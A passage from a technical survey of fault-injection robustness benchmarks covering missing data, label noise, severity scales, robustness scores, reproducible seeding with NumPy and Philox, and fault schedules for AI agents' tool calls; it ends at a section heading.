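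In other studies, the mechanism changed the size of the differences between methods more than their ranking. The imputation model in *CACTI* beat the next best method on share of variance explained by 5.3% under MCAR, 6.1% under MAR and 13.4% under MNAR. Its MNAR tables may have contained more missing values, which could explain part of the larger lead. *TabSODA* (2026) removed 30% of the values from two health surveys. Its model was the most accurate on ordered categories under all three mechanisms and on unordered categories in most settings, but other models sometimes had the lowest error on numerical values in one survey. Both papers tested their own new methods, and a method with a large lead can stay first even when the mechanism changes the ranking of the others.

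Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many tables and can predict on a new one without further training. Tests of their robustness have often varied how many values are missing but not the mechanism that removes them. *Data Language Models* (2026) presents one such model and measures predictions on 15 datasets with up to 70% of values missing, but only under MCAR. Over that range, the score of XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, fell from 0.924 to 0.642 with gaps filled by column means, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The paper uses MAR and MNAR only in a separate test of imputation.

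*Out in the Wild* (Papastergios and Gounaris, 2025) studied another foundation model, TabPFN, on 67 datasets, using Jenga to inject missing values, scaling errors and swapped categories into 10%, 20% or 40% of the rows. TabPFN reads the labelled training rows, called the context, each time it makes predictions. The errors changed its internal representations of both clean and damaged rows, and a clean context usually reduced the change. A specification for such a model must therefore state whether the fault affects the context, the rows to be predicted or both. The study varied the type and rate of errors and the state of the context, so its results can't isolate the effect of the missingness mechanism.

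### Label noise

Labels, the answers a model learns from, can also be wrong for random or systematic reasons. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) trained 22 classification models on 15 tables with deliberately altered labels. Their random noise flips each label with the same probability, while their biased noise flips labels only in a chosen subgroup, such as people living in poverty, with a probability that also depends on the correct label.

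Many models tolerated random noise well. A robust version of gradient-boosted trees, for example, lost only a little accuracy when 40% of labels were flipped. Biased noise of 7% reduced the score of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4% on average. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but Jackson and colleagues conclude that models are generally much less robust to biased noise.

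The damage also may not show up in a model's accuracy. On unemployment data, 30% biased noise increased one model's unfairness by 700%, measured by how much the reliability of its positive predictions differed between groups. The 30% presumably refers to labels in the subgroup, which makes up only 23.4% of the training rows, so the noise would have changed about 7% of all labels.

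## Severity levels and robustness scores

A severity level is a label for a setting of the fault model, and two benchmarks can attach the same label to different settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich number the levels from 1 to 5 both in ImageNet-C and in CIFAR-10-C, a companion benchmark made from tiny photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. For Gaussian noise, the code published with the two benchmarks uses these standard deviations, on a scale where the darkest pixel value is 0 and the brightest is 1:

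| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Gaussian noise at level 3 in CIFAR-10-C is the same as at level 1 in ImageNet-C, and level 5 in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than level 2 in ImageNet-C. Weaker noise makes sense for tiny photographs because a classifier has fewer pixels over which to average it out. But a claim that a classifier "withstands Gaussian noise at severity 5" is ambiguous unless it names the benchmark, because the noise is 10% of the brightness range in CIFAR-10-C and 38% in ImageNet-C.

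The spacing between severity levels also differs. Each level in ImageNet-C has about one and a half times the noise of the level below, while the top three levels in CIFAR-10-C have almost the same noise. An average over the five levels therefore covers a wider range of noise in ImageNet-C than in CIFAR-10-C.

The same severity level isn't equally hard for every type of corruption either. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that hiding an object in fog usually does more harm than changing the brightness.

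### Continuous severity and its endpoints

The upper endpoint of a continuous severity s is difficult to choose and requires judgement. Windmann and colleagues drew partly on published fault sizes but describe their final endpoints as standardised stress-test settings. Brandt and colleagues leave open whether a maximum other than 3 standardised units would change their rankings.

It would in the ten-reading example. Suppose the noise on the nine inputs rises from 0 to K standardised units (1.5K °C) as s goes from 0 to 1, and the tester averages the squared error evenly over s. The last-value forecaster's average is 1 + 0.75K², and the averaging forecaster's is 2.78 + 0.083K².

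| Strongest noise (K) | Last-value forecaster | Averaging forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in SensorFault-Bench | 1.75 | 2.86 |
| 3, as in MuViS-C | 7.75 | 3.53 |

The last-value forecaster wins if K is below about 1.63 and loses if K is above that value. Both tests run from "severity 0" to "severity 1".

Testing only at s = 1 would make the result depend even more on the endpoint. It would also miss differences in where models start to fail, since two models can have the same error at full severity even though one failed at a much lower severity. Windmann and colleagues therefore average over the whole range.

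### The scores

ImageNet-C's main score is the mean corruption error (mCE). Let E(l, c) be a classifier's error rate under corruption c at level l, and let A(l, c) be AlexNet's error rate on the same images. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

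A classifier can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images. To remove this effect, the Relative mCE subtracts the classifier's clean error from each E and AlexNet's clean error from each A before dividing. Clean error and mCE both fell from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but many of the newer networks had a worse Relative mCE than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed.

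For MuViS-C, Brandt and colleagues use the mean performance under corruption (mPC). RMSE is the root mean squared error, and the average covers every fault d, channel c and severity s in the test grid:

mPC = average of RMSE(d, c, s)

The relative performance under corruption is

rPC = mPC / RMSE_clean

Dividing the error under a fault by the clean error can rank two classifiers in the opposite order from subtracting the clean error. Suppose one classifier's error rises from 5% to 15% and another's from 20% to 35%. The first has the smaller increase (10 points against 15) but the larger ratio (3 against 1.75).

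Windmann and colleagues use mean squared error (MSE) and look for the worst fault. For fault p, with severity averaged out, the degradation is

D(p) = MSE(p) / MSE_clean

The worst-scenario degradation, D_w, is the largest D(p) among the eight faults. The benchmark reports it with the clean error and the error under the worst fault, MSE_w. Taking the maximum prevents seven harmless faults from hiding one disastrous fault, but it also means that most of the faults don't affect a model's headline score. TimeCompress, for example, was never the worst fault in the benchmark's 84 results for model architectures, so leaving it out would have changed none of them.

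Brandt and colleagues add a score, the baseline crossing severity s_cross, for the point at which a model stops being useful. It is the lowest tested severity at which some fault on some channel makes the model no better than a naive predictor that always guesses the training mean. Suppose this predictor guesses 20.5 °C for the tenth temperature reading and misses by 1.5 °C. If severity is tested in steps of 0.05, Gaussian noise makes the last-value forecaster no better than this predictor at s = 0.75 if K = 1, but at s = 0.25 if K = 3. The noise is about 1.1 °C in both cases.

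### The weighting of severities

An average over severities needs a weight for each severity, and the weights can decide which model scores better. Suppose that at severity s, model A's degradation is 1 + s and model B's is 1 + 1.8s². Model B degrades less than model A up to s = 0.56, but more above that.

| Severities in the average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All from 0 to 1, weighted equally | 1.50 | 1.60 |
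| All from 0 to 1, weighted by 2(1 − s) | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, weighted equally | 1.60 | 1.79 |
| All from 0 to 0.5, weighted equally | 1.25 | 1.15 |

Weighting by 2(1 − s) gives mild faults more influence and reverses the ranking. Lowering the upper endpoint to 0.5 does the same. The five-step grid leaves out s = 0, so it gives strong faults more influence than a continuous average does. Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own weights.

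Equal weights are a convention. In a particular plant, mild faults may well be more common than severe ones, and weights of 2(1 − s) would then be more accurate, but only records from that plant could show whether they are.

### Results from SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues tested seven forecasters on four datasets under eight faults. They trained five on each dataset: DLinear (a linear model), GRU (a recurrent network), ModernTCN (a convolutional network), TSMixer (built from simple fully connected layers) and PatchTST (which reads the series in patches). The sixth, SeasonalNaive, repeats either the last value or the last day. The seventh is the pretrained model Chronos-2, which had no training on these datasets.

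| Dataset and target | Lowest clean error | Lowest D_w | Lowest error under worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing: fine-particle pollution, 6 hours ahead | GRU, 0.281 | TSMixer, 1.153 | GRU, 0.352 |
| Wind turbine: power, 6 hours ahead | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 1.064 | GRU, 0.368 |
| ETTh1 (electricity transformer): all 7 channels, 96 hours ahead | PatchTST, 0.431 | GRU, 1.064 | DLinear, 0.548 |
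| Traffic: 862 road sensors, 96 hours ahead | PatchTST, 0.453 | DLinear, 1.177 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

On ETTh1 and Traffic, each of the three measures picks a different model. The full figures for ETTh1 show why:

| Model on ETTh1 | Clean error | D_w | Error under worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.431 | 1.312 | 0.566 |
| DLinear | 0.438 | 1.251 | 0.548 |
| ModernTCN | 0.462 | 1.216 | 0.562 |
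| TSMixer | 0.475 | 1.169 | 0.555 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 1.448 | 0.718 |
| SeasonalNaive | 0.634 | 1.288 | 0.817 |
| GRU | 0.664 | 1.064 | 0.707 |

GRU has the best degradation score because it starts with the highest error on clean data. That error is higher than the errors of the first four models in the table under their worst faults, so almost nobody should choose GRU for this task. DLinear's lead in the last column is small (0.548 against 0.555 for TSMixer).

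Degradation divides the error under a fault by the clean error, so it can also mislead when the task changes. When the models forecast only ETTh1's oil temperature, cutting the horizon from 96 hours to 6 raised their worst-scenario degradation from 1.4–2.0 to 5.6–7.5, even though their errors under the worst fault fell from 0.18–0.26 to 0.11–0.16. The clean errors fell by a much larger proportion, to about 0.02.

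Chronos-2 had the largest degradation on both ETTh1 and Traffic, reaching 1.911 on Traffic. On the wind turbine, it had the second-lowest degradation, but its clean error (0.401) was higher than that of repeating the last value (0.389).

**Training seeds.** Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and model selection with two more seeds. The 12 winners in the first table stayed the same. For 18 of the 20 combinations of trained model and dataset, D_w varied by at most 0.118. The largest exception was PatchTST on the Beijing data, which scored 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347 with the three seeds, although its clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338. Among 14 PatchTST configurations with nearly equal validation loss at the second seed, the four that combined a large internal width with a high learning rate had an average degradation of 2.388, compared with 1.332 for the other ten, and were most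 sensitive to spikes. A single training run can therefore give a badly wrong impression of an architecture's robustness, and the clean error does not reveal the problem.

Redrawing the test windows and faults while keeping the trained models unchanged had less effect. Across four new draws, D_w changed by an average of 0.037 on the Beijing data and by less on the other datasets. The largest single change was 0.106.

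Only the severity weight 2(1 − s) changed which model had the lowest error under its worst fault on two of the four datasets. ModernTCN narrowly replaced GRU on the wind turbine dataset, and PatchTST replaced ModernTCN on Traffic. The model with the lowest degradation stayed the same on all four. The change on Traffic resembles the example of models A and B. PatchTST has a lower clean error than ModernTCN there but degrades more, so it gains when mild faults count for more.

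Holding the number of affected channels constant had much the same effect on the other three datasets as on ETTh1. The average D_w fell by up to 0.102 when a quarter of the eligible channels were affected and rose by up to 0.148 when half were. The models' ranking changed little. Results were least stable on Traffic with half the channels affected, where the worst fault changed for five of the seven models but stayed in the same broad class.

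The benchmark also compares seven methods for making models more robust. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to increase its error, reduced average D_w by 0.136 on the Beijing data and 0.059 on the wind turbine. It had no effect on ETTh1 and raised D_w by 0.023 on Traffic, even though it lowered the error under the worst fault there. RevIN, which rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, lowered the clean error on ETTh1 and Traffic but increased average degradation on all four datasets. Windmann and colleagues suggest this may be because a lasting fault changes the statistics that RevIN relies on.

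Some of these effects depend on the weighting. Five of 24 average effects for adversarial training, RevIN and training on other faults changed sign under the weight 2(1 − s). For instance, RevIN's effect on Traffic's worst-fault error went from an increase of 0.071 to a decrease of 0.002.

### Results from MuViS-C

Brandt and colleagues tested six architectures on nine datasets from six fields, including air quality, heart rate, batteries and motor racing. They applied ten faults to one channel at a time, at 20 severities from 0.05 to 1. The heart-rate data has six channels, so they ran 1,200 tests per model on it. They also trained three more-robust versions of one architecture, TST, which is a transformer (a neural network that learns which time steps to combine).

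The table summarises the results across datasets. For clean error and mPC, a value of 1 would mean the model was best on every dataset. The last column is the average rank by baseline crossing severity. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Clean error | mPC | rPC | Crossing rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 | 5.6 |
| CatBoost | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 | 4.9 |
| ModernTCN | 1.027 | 1.403 | 2.112 | 5.9 |
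| PatchTSMixer | 1.889 | 1.705 | 1.395 | 6.2 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.222 | 1.209 | 1.529 | 3.5 |
| TST | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 | 6.2 |
| TST, adversarial training | 1.764 | 1.430 | 1.253 | 4.4 |
| TST, sensor dropout | 1.687 | 1.618 | 1.482 | 4.4 |
| TST, fault pretraining | 1.601 | 1.318 | 1.272 | 3.7 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data but had the worst rPC. The tree-based models, XGBoost and CatBoost, had low errors under faults without any special training. CatBoost has the lower mPC in the table, but XGBoost has the better average rank (2.3 against 2.6), so which of the two did better depends on how one combines the datasets.

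On the battery data, rPC heavily penalizes models with low clean error. ModernTCN's rPC is 9.2 and PatchTSMixer's is 2.6, yet ModernTCN has the slightly lower error under faults (0.08 against 0.09). On heart rate, ModernTCN's average error more than doubled under faults, from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, but stayed well below XGBoost's clean error of 9.5. On tyre temperature, its error rose nearly fivefold, to 38% above that of the naive predictor. A benchmark with only one of these datasets would have given a misleading picture of ModernTCN.

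All three robust versions of TST had a lower rPC than the original and a higher clean error. Adversarial training produced the lowest rPC of any model, but it reduced mPC only from 1.476 to 1.430. The loss of accuracy offset most of the gain in relative robustness.

The benefit of sensor dropout, which blanks out random channels during training, depends on having a fault detector. Its results in the table are mediocre, but it did much better when Brandt and colleagues assumed that an operator could detect a faulty channel and replace it with its training mean. Under that assumption, its rPC was 1.034, against 1.718 for the original TST, and it ranked first on every dataset.

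In 19 of the 81 combinations of model and dataset, the model was no better than the naive predictor at the lowest severity, 0.05. A crossing at this severity may show that the model relies heavily on one sensor, rather than that it is sensitive to small faults. This is because one of the ten faults, the hard fault, freezes a channel completely at any severity, and severity only sets the value at which it freezes. For ModernTCN on tyre temperature, replacing one channel with its mean was enough to raise the average error to 11.2, above the naive predictor's error of about 8.3. The differences between models in crossing severity were not statistically significant (p = 0.187), unlike those in mPC and rPC.

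Averaging can hide a model's dependence on a single sensor. In the chemical-plant data, each fault affects one of 33 channels. If a model relied on one sensor and its error doubled whenever that sensor failed, its rPC would be only about 1.03. Most models stayed within about 1% of their clean error on this dataset, which could mean that they are robust or that most of the sensors have little effect on their predictions.

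### Comparing the two benchmarks

Both studies found that the most accurate model on clean data is often not the most robust, and that no model performs best on every dataset. They also found that methods for improving robustness can reduce accuracy or help against only some faults. These conclusions are more convincing because the studies used different tasks and scores, although their research teams overlap.

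The scores themselves can't be compared, because the designs differ in too many ways:

| | SensorFault-Bench | MuViS-C |
|---|---|---|
| Task | forecast future values | estimate an unmeasured quantity |
| Channels affected | one to half of those eligible; all for MissingData | one |
| Severities | random, from 0 to 1 | 20 fixed steps |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 1 standardised unit | 3 standardised units |
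| Error | mean squared | root mean squared |
| Combining faults | the worst | the average |
| Training seeds | three | one |

The type of error alone makes a large difference to the degradation score. With noise of up to 1 standardised unit, the last-value forecaster in the temperature example has a degradation of 1.75 in squared error, but 1.30 if the tester averages root mean squared errors. With MuViS-C's stronger noise and 20 severities, the degradation in root mean squared error rises to 2.64.

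ModernTCN appears in both benchmarks, and both use air-quality data from Beijing. Its worst-scenario degradation in SensorFault-Bench is 1.502, or about 1.23 after taking the square root, and its rPC for fine particles in MuViS-C is 1.149. These scores are not directly comparable, because the SensorFault-Bench score is for the worst of eight faults on up to half of the channels, while the MuViS-C score is an average over ten faults on single channels. They therefore do not show that ModernTCN copes better with faults when estimating pollution than when forecasting it.

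The results for adversarial training are also hard to compare. In MuViS-C, Brandt and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well the model withstood offsets, noise and a lost channel. The final test includes the same faults, but at many more severities and on every channel. In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues chose the settings using only clean data. This difference may partly explain why adversarial training improved rPC so much in MuViS-C but had mixed effects in SensorFault-Bench. MuViS-C also tested it on only one architecture with one training seed, and PatchTST's results on the Beijing data show how much results can change with a second seed.

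## Regenerating the same perturbed data from parameters and seeds

A publisher can share a fault draw by releasing the perturbed data, or by releasing the parameters and a seed so others can regenerate it. The second option takes much less storage, since a seed is a single number and ImageNet-C has 3.75 million images (75 corruptions of each of 50,000 photographs). But the seed fixes only the start of the calculation, so a difference in any later step can change the data.

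| Step | What can change the result |
|---|---|
| The seed starts a generator, which produces random integers | the type of generator and the rule that turns a seed into its starting state |
| The library converts the integers into normal or other random values | the conversion method, the library version and the processor |
| Each sample takes its values from the stream | the order of the samples, the number of parallel workers and how many values earlier samples used |
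| The fault formula combines the random values with the clean data | 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and the order of additions |
| The program crops or resizes the result | the order of the two operations and the interpolation method |
| The program rounds the values and saves a file | the rounding rule, the file format and the compression setting |

Some of these changes affect only the last digit of a value. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Rounding can enlarge such differences. If one computer calculates a pixel as 127.4999 and another as 127.5001, the saved values are 127 and 128.

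Other changes replace the random values altogether, and a common one is a change in the number of parallel workers loading the data. Suppose each worker has its own random stream and the workers take turns loading batches. With two workers, the third batch goes to the first worker and uses the second part of its stream. With four workers, it goes to the third worker and uses the first part of a different stream. A faster computer with more workers can therefore produce different faults from the same seed.

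### What NumPy and PyTorch promise

Many fault models use the random-number functions of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, or PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. Both guarantee less reproducibility than many users probably expect. The table summarises NumPy's *Compatibility policy*, the page on its Philox generator and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026).

| Software | What the documentation promises | What it does not promise |
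|---|---|---|
| NumPy's Generator, the current interface | the same stream for the same underlying generator, seed, sequence of calls, NumPy build, environment and machine | the same stream in a later version or on another machine |
| NumPy's default_rng, the usual way to create a Generator | the same as above | that it will keep using the same underlying generator |
| NumPy's Philox, one of the underlying generators | the same random integers for a fixed seed | the same normal values calculated from those integers |
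| NumPy's RandomState, the old interface | almost no further changes, even to correct errors | the same values on every machine and build |
| PyTorch | the same random numbers in the same environment, if the user sets the seed and removes other sources of randomness | the same results across releases, platforms, or processors and graphics cards |

NumPy's developers may change a Generator's stream in a feature release to make it faster, or in a bug-fix release to correct an error. According to NumPy's *What's New or Different*, Generator no longer offers the Box-Muller method that the older RandomState interface uses for normal values, so it cannot reproduce RandomState's Gaussian noise, even from the same seed.

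Edits that look harmless can also change the random values a script draws. NumPy does not guarantee that five separate requests for one random number give the same values as one request for five. In practice they rarely differ, but a tester who speeds up a script by drawing whole arrays at once should check. Values can also differ between platforms because integer sizes vary. *NEP 19*, the proposal behind NumPy's current random-number policy, explains that a calculation can overflow on one platform and not on another, which changes every later value in the stream.

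*NEP 19* describes the usual way to reproduce results exactly, which is to fix the version of every piece of software involved. Results can still differ between processors, and old versions may eventually stop running on new machines.

### Why one global seed fails

Many scripts set one seed at the start and then draw each sample's random values in turn from the same stream. A sample's fault depends on the order in which the samples are processed, so a change to one sample can alter the faults in many others.

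The temperature series shows the problem if its random values come from a single stream. In the noise specification given earlier, the nine inputs receive the values 0.4, −1.2, 0.6, 0, −0.8, 1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −1, each multiplied by 0.75 °C.

| Change to the script | Random value for the ninth reading | Perturbed ninth reading (°C) | Error of the last-value forecaster (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 20.25 | 1.75 |
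| Leave out the first reading | 0.2 | 21.15 | 0.85 |
| Process the readings in reverse order | 0.4 | 21.3 | 0.7 |

The last-value forecaster doesn't use the first reading, yet leaving that reading out halves its error. Adding a reading at the start would shift the values in the other direction, so the ninth reading would get a tenth value, which the original test never used.

Changing the severity can have the same effect. In MuViS-C, for example, higher severity makes spikes more frequent. If a program draws a random size only for readings that get a spike, it draws more numbers from the stream at higher severity, which changes the faults in all later samples.

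### A separate stream for each sample

The remedy is to give every combination of sample, fault and severity its own stream:

1. Give each sample a permanent identifier, such as its original file name, rather than its position in a list.
2. Write the dataset version, sample identifier, fault name and severity as one label in a fixed format.
3. Convert the label into a 128-bit number with a published hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed size.
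4. Use that number as the key of a counter-based generator and set the counter to zero.
5. Take all of the sample's random values from this stream.

A counter-based generator, such as NumPy's Philox, calculates each value directly from a key and a counter, without producing the earlier values first. NumPy's *Philox counter-based RNG* explains that Philox encrypts the counter with the key and that different keys give independent streams.

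```
function stream(version, sample_id, fault, severity):
    label = join([version, sample_id, fault, severity], "|")
    key   = first 128 bits of SHA256(label)
    return Philox(key = key, counter = 0)

for each sample, in any order and on any worker:
    rng = stream("v1", sample.id, "gaussian_noise", "0.50")
    z   = standard_normal(rng, length(sample.x))
    save(sample.id, z, sample.x + 0.50 * sigma * z)
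```

The label records the severity as text because a program might store 0.3 as 0.30000000000000004, which would give a different key. Python's built-in hash function is unsuitable because by default it gives the same text a different number each time the program starts.

Simply adding a sample's number to a global seed is risky. With ten samples numbered from 0 to 9, a global seed of 100 gives seeds 100 to 109, and 101 gives 101 to 110. Nine of the ten streams are the same, so the second run is hardly a new test. NumPy's *Parallel random number generation* warns against this method and recommends passing the two numbers as a list, which NumPy then hashes. Its example identifies each worker, but fault models should identify each sample instead, because the number of workers may change.

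Two labels could produce the same key, but this is extremely unlikely. According to NumPy's documentation, the chance of a collision among n streams is about n² × 2⁻¹²⁸, even on pessimistic assumptions. For the 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C, that is about 4 in 10²⁶.

The version in the label should change only when the publisher wants new fault draws. If adding one photograph changed the version, every other photograph would also get a new draw, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

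Including the severity in the label gives each level fresh random values, so the error on a single sample can fall as severity rises. At s = 0.5, the ninth temperature reading gets the random value −1, and the last-value forecaster misses by 1.75 °C. At s = 1, the noise is twice as strong, but a fresh random value of 0.6 would reduce the error to 0.1 °C. Averaging over many samples removes this effect. A tester can also leave the severity out of the label, so that all levels share the same random values. The error at s = 1 would then be 2.5 °C, and any difference between levels would come from severity alone.

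Philox's guarantee covers only the random integers, which a mask can use directly. For a loss rate of 30%, the program removes a reading if its 64-bit integer is below 0.3 × 2⁶⁴. Normally distributed values need a conversion that may change in a later version, so the pseudocode also saves z.

### ImageNet-C in TensorFlow Datasets

Even when the random numbers are fixed, the steps that follow can still vary. TensorFlow Datasets, a library that prepares datasets for machine learning, has its own version of ImageNet-C, which it generates from original ImageNet files supplied by the user. It covers all 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones. According to the catalogue entry, "The randomness is fixed so that regeneration is deterministic."

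The images changed between versions. Version 3.1.0, the default, added corruptions missing from version 0.0.1 and corrected the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing.

The order of cropping and resizing can greatly change how much of a photograph remains. If the photograph is 512 pixels wide and high, shrinking it to 256 pixels and then cutting out the central 224 keeps 87.5% of its width. Cutting out the central 256 pixels first and then shrinking them to 224 keeps only 50%. Both images are 224 pixels wide, the size this dataset uses, but the same noise pattern would cover different parts of the scene. The release notes don't state which order the first version used. File encoding can also change a classifier's accuracy, because formats such as JPEG alter pixel values to save space.

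Two research groups could therefore use the same library, corruption and severity level and still test their classifiers on different images. Papers that use this dataset should state its version number, although readers may still be unable to find out what changed. The catalogue's only note on version 5.0.0 is "No release notes".

### Text perturbations written by a language model

A program can exactly regenerate text perturbations that follow simple rules, such as replacing every space with a tab. Paraphrases written by a language model are harder to regenerate because the model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and companies that offer models over the internet may not let users set the seed. If a company updates or withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can regenerate the paraphrases it wrote.

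Running a model locally removes the second problem, which is why the benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses a local model. The tester can also make the model choose the most probable token (a word or part of a word) at every step. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) does this in a tool for injecting faults into language models. The tool requires the same prompt to produce the same output every time. Small arithmetic differences can still change the output. PyTorch has several routines for one of the main calculations in a language model, and they add numbers in different orders. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this could change which one the model picks, and the rest of the sentence may then change too.

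The practical solution is to generate the paraphrases once, check that they keep the original meaning and publish the text. The model's name, prompt and settings are useful for making more paraphrases of the same kind, but they can't replace the published text.

The exact wording of a paraphrase matters more for some scores than for others. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 configurations, which included paraphrases, different examples in the prompt, random strings and changes to how randomly the model picks its words. The configuration had only a minor effect on average performance, so a new set of paraphrases might well give similar averages. But their main robustness score counts a question only if the model gives equivalent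 answers in all 24 configurations, so changing one paraphrase can change whether a question counts.

### Faults in an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools, for example to book a flight or read a sensor, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Testers inject faults by changing what a tool returns. They can't prepare all the perturbed inputs in advance, because the agent's earlier actions determine its later inputs. If the agent searches for a different flight, it gets different results and may then make different calls.

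Testers can instead publish a fault schedule that specifies which call fails and how. Suppose an agent can call a tool that returns the latest temperature, 21 °C, and the schedule subtracts 4.5 °C from the second call's result. An agent that checks the temperature twice gets 21 °C and then 16.5 °C, but an agent that checks it only once never encounters the fault.

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) provides 6,800 tasks, each with a written fault plan. A plan can trigger a fault on a particular tool, on the nth call, on certain arguments or at random with a fixed seed. The tools are simulators that always respond the same way to the same calls. The three agents in the paper follow fixed rules, so a second tester can replay their runs exactly. If the agent were a language model, the tester could replay the tools and the fault plan but not necessarily the agent's choices.

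If a schedule counts calls to all tools, the fault almost always occurs, but it may hit different tools in different runs. Counting calls to only one tool keeps the target the same, but the fault won't occur if the agent doesn't call that tool often enough. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks. Each faulty run had one fault, set for the first suitable call from about step T/2 onwards, where T is the number of user messages in the task. Timeouts and silently wrong values, which could affect any tool, occurred in 99% and 97% of runs. A missing tool and a renamed parameter, which were tied to one tool, occurred in only 71% and 74%.

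Kraishan excluded the 226 runs, out of 1,920, in which the planned fault never occurred. Excluding them is reasonable because they can't be used to assess how an agent handles the fault, but the models' choices then partly determine which runs count. *SSCBench* (2026) also analyses only runs in which the agent encountered the fault, and it separately reports those in which the agent never used the affected information. It gives an agent a faulty task only if the agent has already solved the clean version, so two agents may be tested on different tasks.

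### Random tool failures in ReliabilityBench

Other benchmarks make each call fail with a stated probability. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), for example, rejects tool calls at random with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, gives more detail, with three levels that differ in both the rate and the mix of faults:

| Level | Chance of a fault per call | Mix of faults |
|---|---|---|
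| Light | 7.5% | 40% timeouts, 30% slow responses, 30% empty responses |
| Medium | 17.5% | 25% timeouts, 25% temporary rate limits, 20% partial responses, 15% changed data formats, 15% outdated data |
| Heavy | 27.5% | 15% each of timeouts, lost connections, permanent rate limits and partial responses; 20% each of changed data formats and cascading failures |

A rate limit rejects requests from an agent that has sent too many. The heavy level makes faults more frequent than the light level does, and it adds faults that the agent can't overcome by trying again.

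The chance of encountering a fault also rises with the number of calls. At the medium level, the chance of at least one fault is 32% for an agent that makes two calls and 62% for one that makes five.

Gupta ran 1,280 trials on 20 tasks with two models that were already dated, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. To compare types of fault, he ran 80 trials of each at the medium level:

| Fault | Successful trials out of 80 | Success rate |
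|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixed faults | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but they caused only two more failures than the mixed faults and four more than timeouts. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The paper gives the rates and weights but no seed, so another tester can reproduce the distribution of faults but not the same faults. The two agent designs compared also received different random draws. ReAct encountered 47 faults and recovered from 38, while Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures, encountered 52 and recovered from 35. Reflexion's faults may have been harder as well as more numerous.

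Separate streams would reduce this problem. If the label contains the task, the tool and a count of the calls made to that tool so far, the second flight search in a task either fails for every agent or for none, whatever other calls each agent made before it. Agents that made different numbers of calls would still encounter different numbers of faults.

### Recorded traces

Even with a fixed schedule, one run can be a poor guide to a fault's effect, because agents behave differently each time. Kraishan ran the same models on the same tasks twice without any fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs ended in the same state as a clean run. This is within the normal variation between runs, though it would look like severe damage if compared with 100%. Only a missing tool clearly reduced agreement with a clean run, to 39.9%.

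One way to avoid this variation is to leave the language model out of the main test. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) compared fault-recovery methods on 100 tasks, using predictable tools and the same fault schedules for every method. Their own method completed 98.8% of the tasks, compared with 94.5% for simply retrying. They tested it separately with a live model, on a smaller scale.

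Another approach is to record a clean run and replay it. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) save every tool response under the tool's name, arguments and call number. They then rerun the agent with exactly one saved response changed. When they repeated 36 of their 120 test scenarios, every pass or fail result stayed the same. This result isn't directly comparable with Kraishan's 63.3%, because two runs can both pass and still end in different states.

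The saved responses help only while the agent repeats its earlier calls. If it reacts to the fault by making a new call, the software sends that call to the real tool, whose answer may have changed since the recording. Simulated tools avoid this problem because they can answer new calls repeatably.

A full trace makes it possible to check what happened in a run. It should contain:

- the model, its version and its settings
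- every message and tool call, in order, with its arguments
- the tool's original response and the response that the agent received
- the fault injected into each call, if any, and the random value that triggered it
- the final state of the tools and their data

The software described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) attaches a label for each fault to the record of the call it affected, so a reader doesn't have to match two separate logs. If someone later uses the traces to test fault detectors, such labels can reveal the correct answers, so *When Agentic Executions Fail* removes fault labels from the detectors' input. It also compares each faulty trace with a clean run on the same input to check that the fault left a visible sign.

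With a full trace, a second tester can recalculate the scores or apply a new scoring rule without running the agent again. Testing a different agent also requires the fault schedule and working tools, because the new agent may make calls that the trace doesn't contain.

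## Why both the clean and the perturbed data should be published

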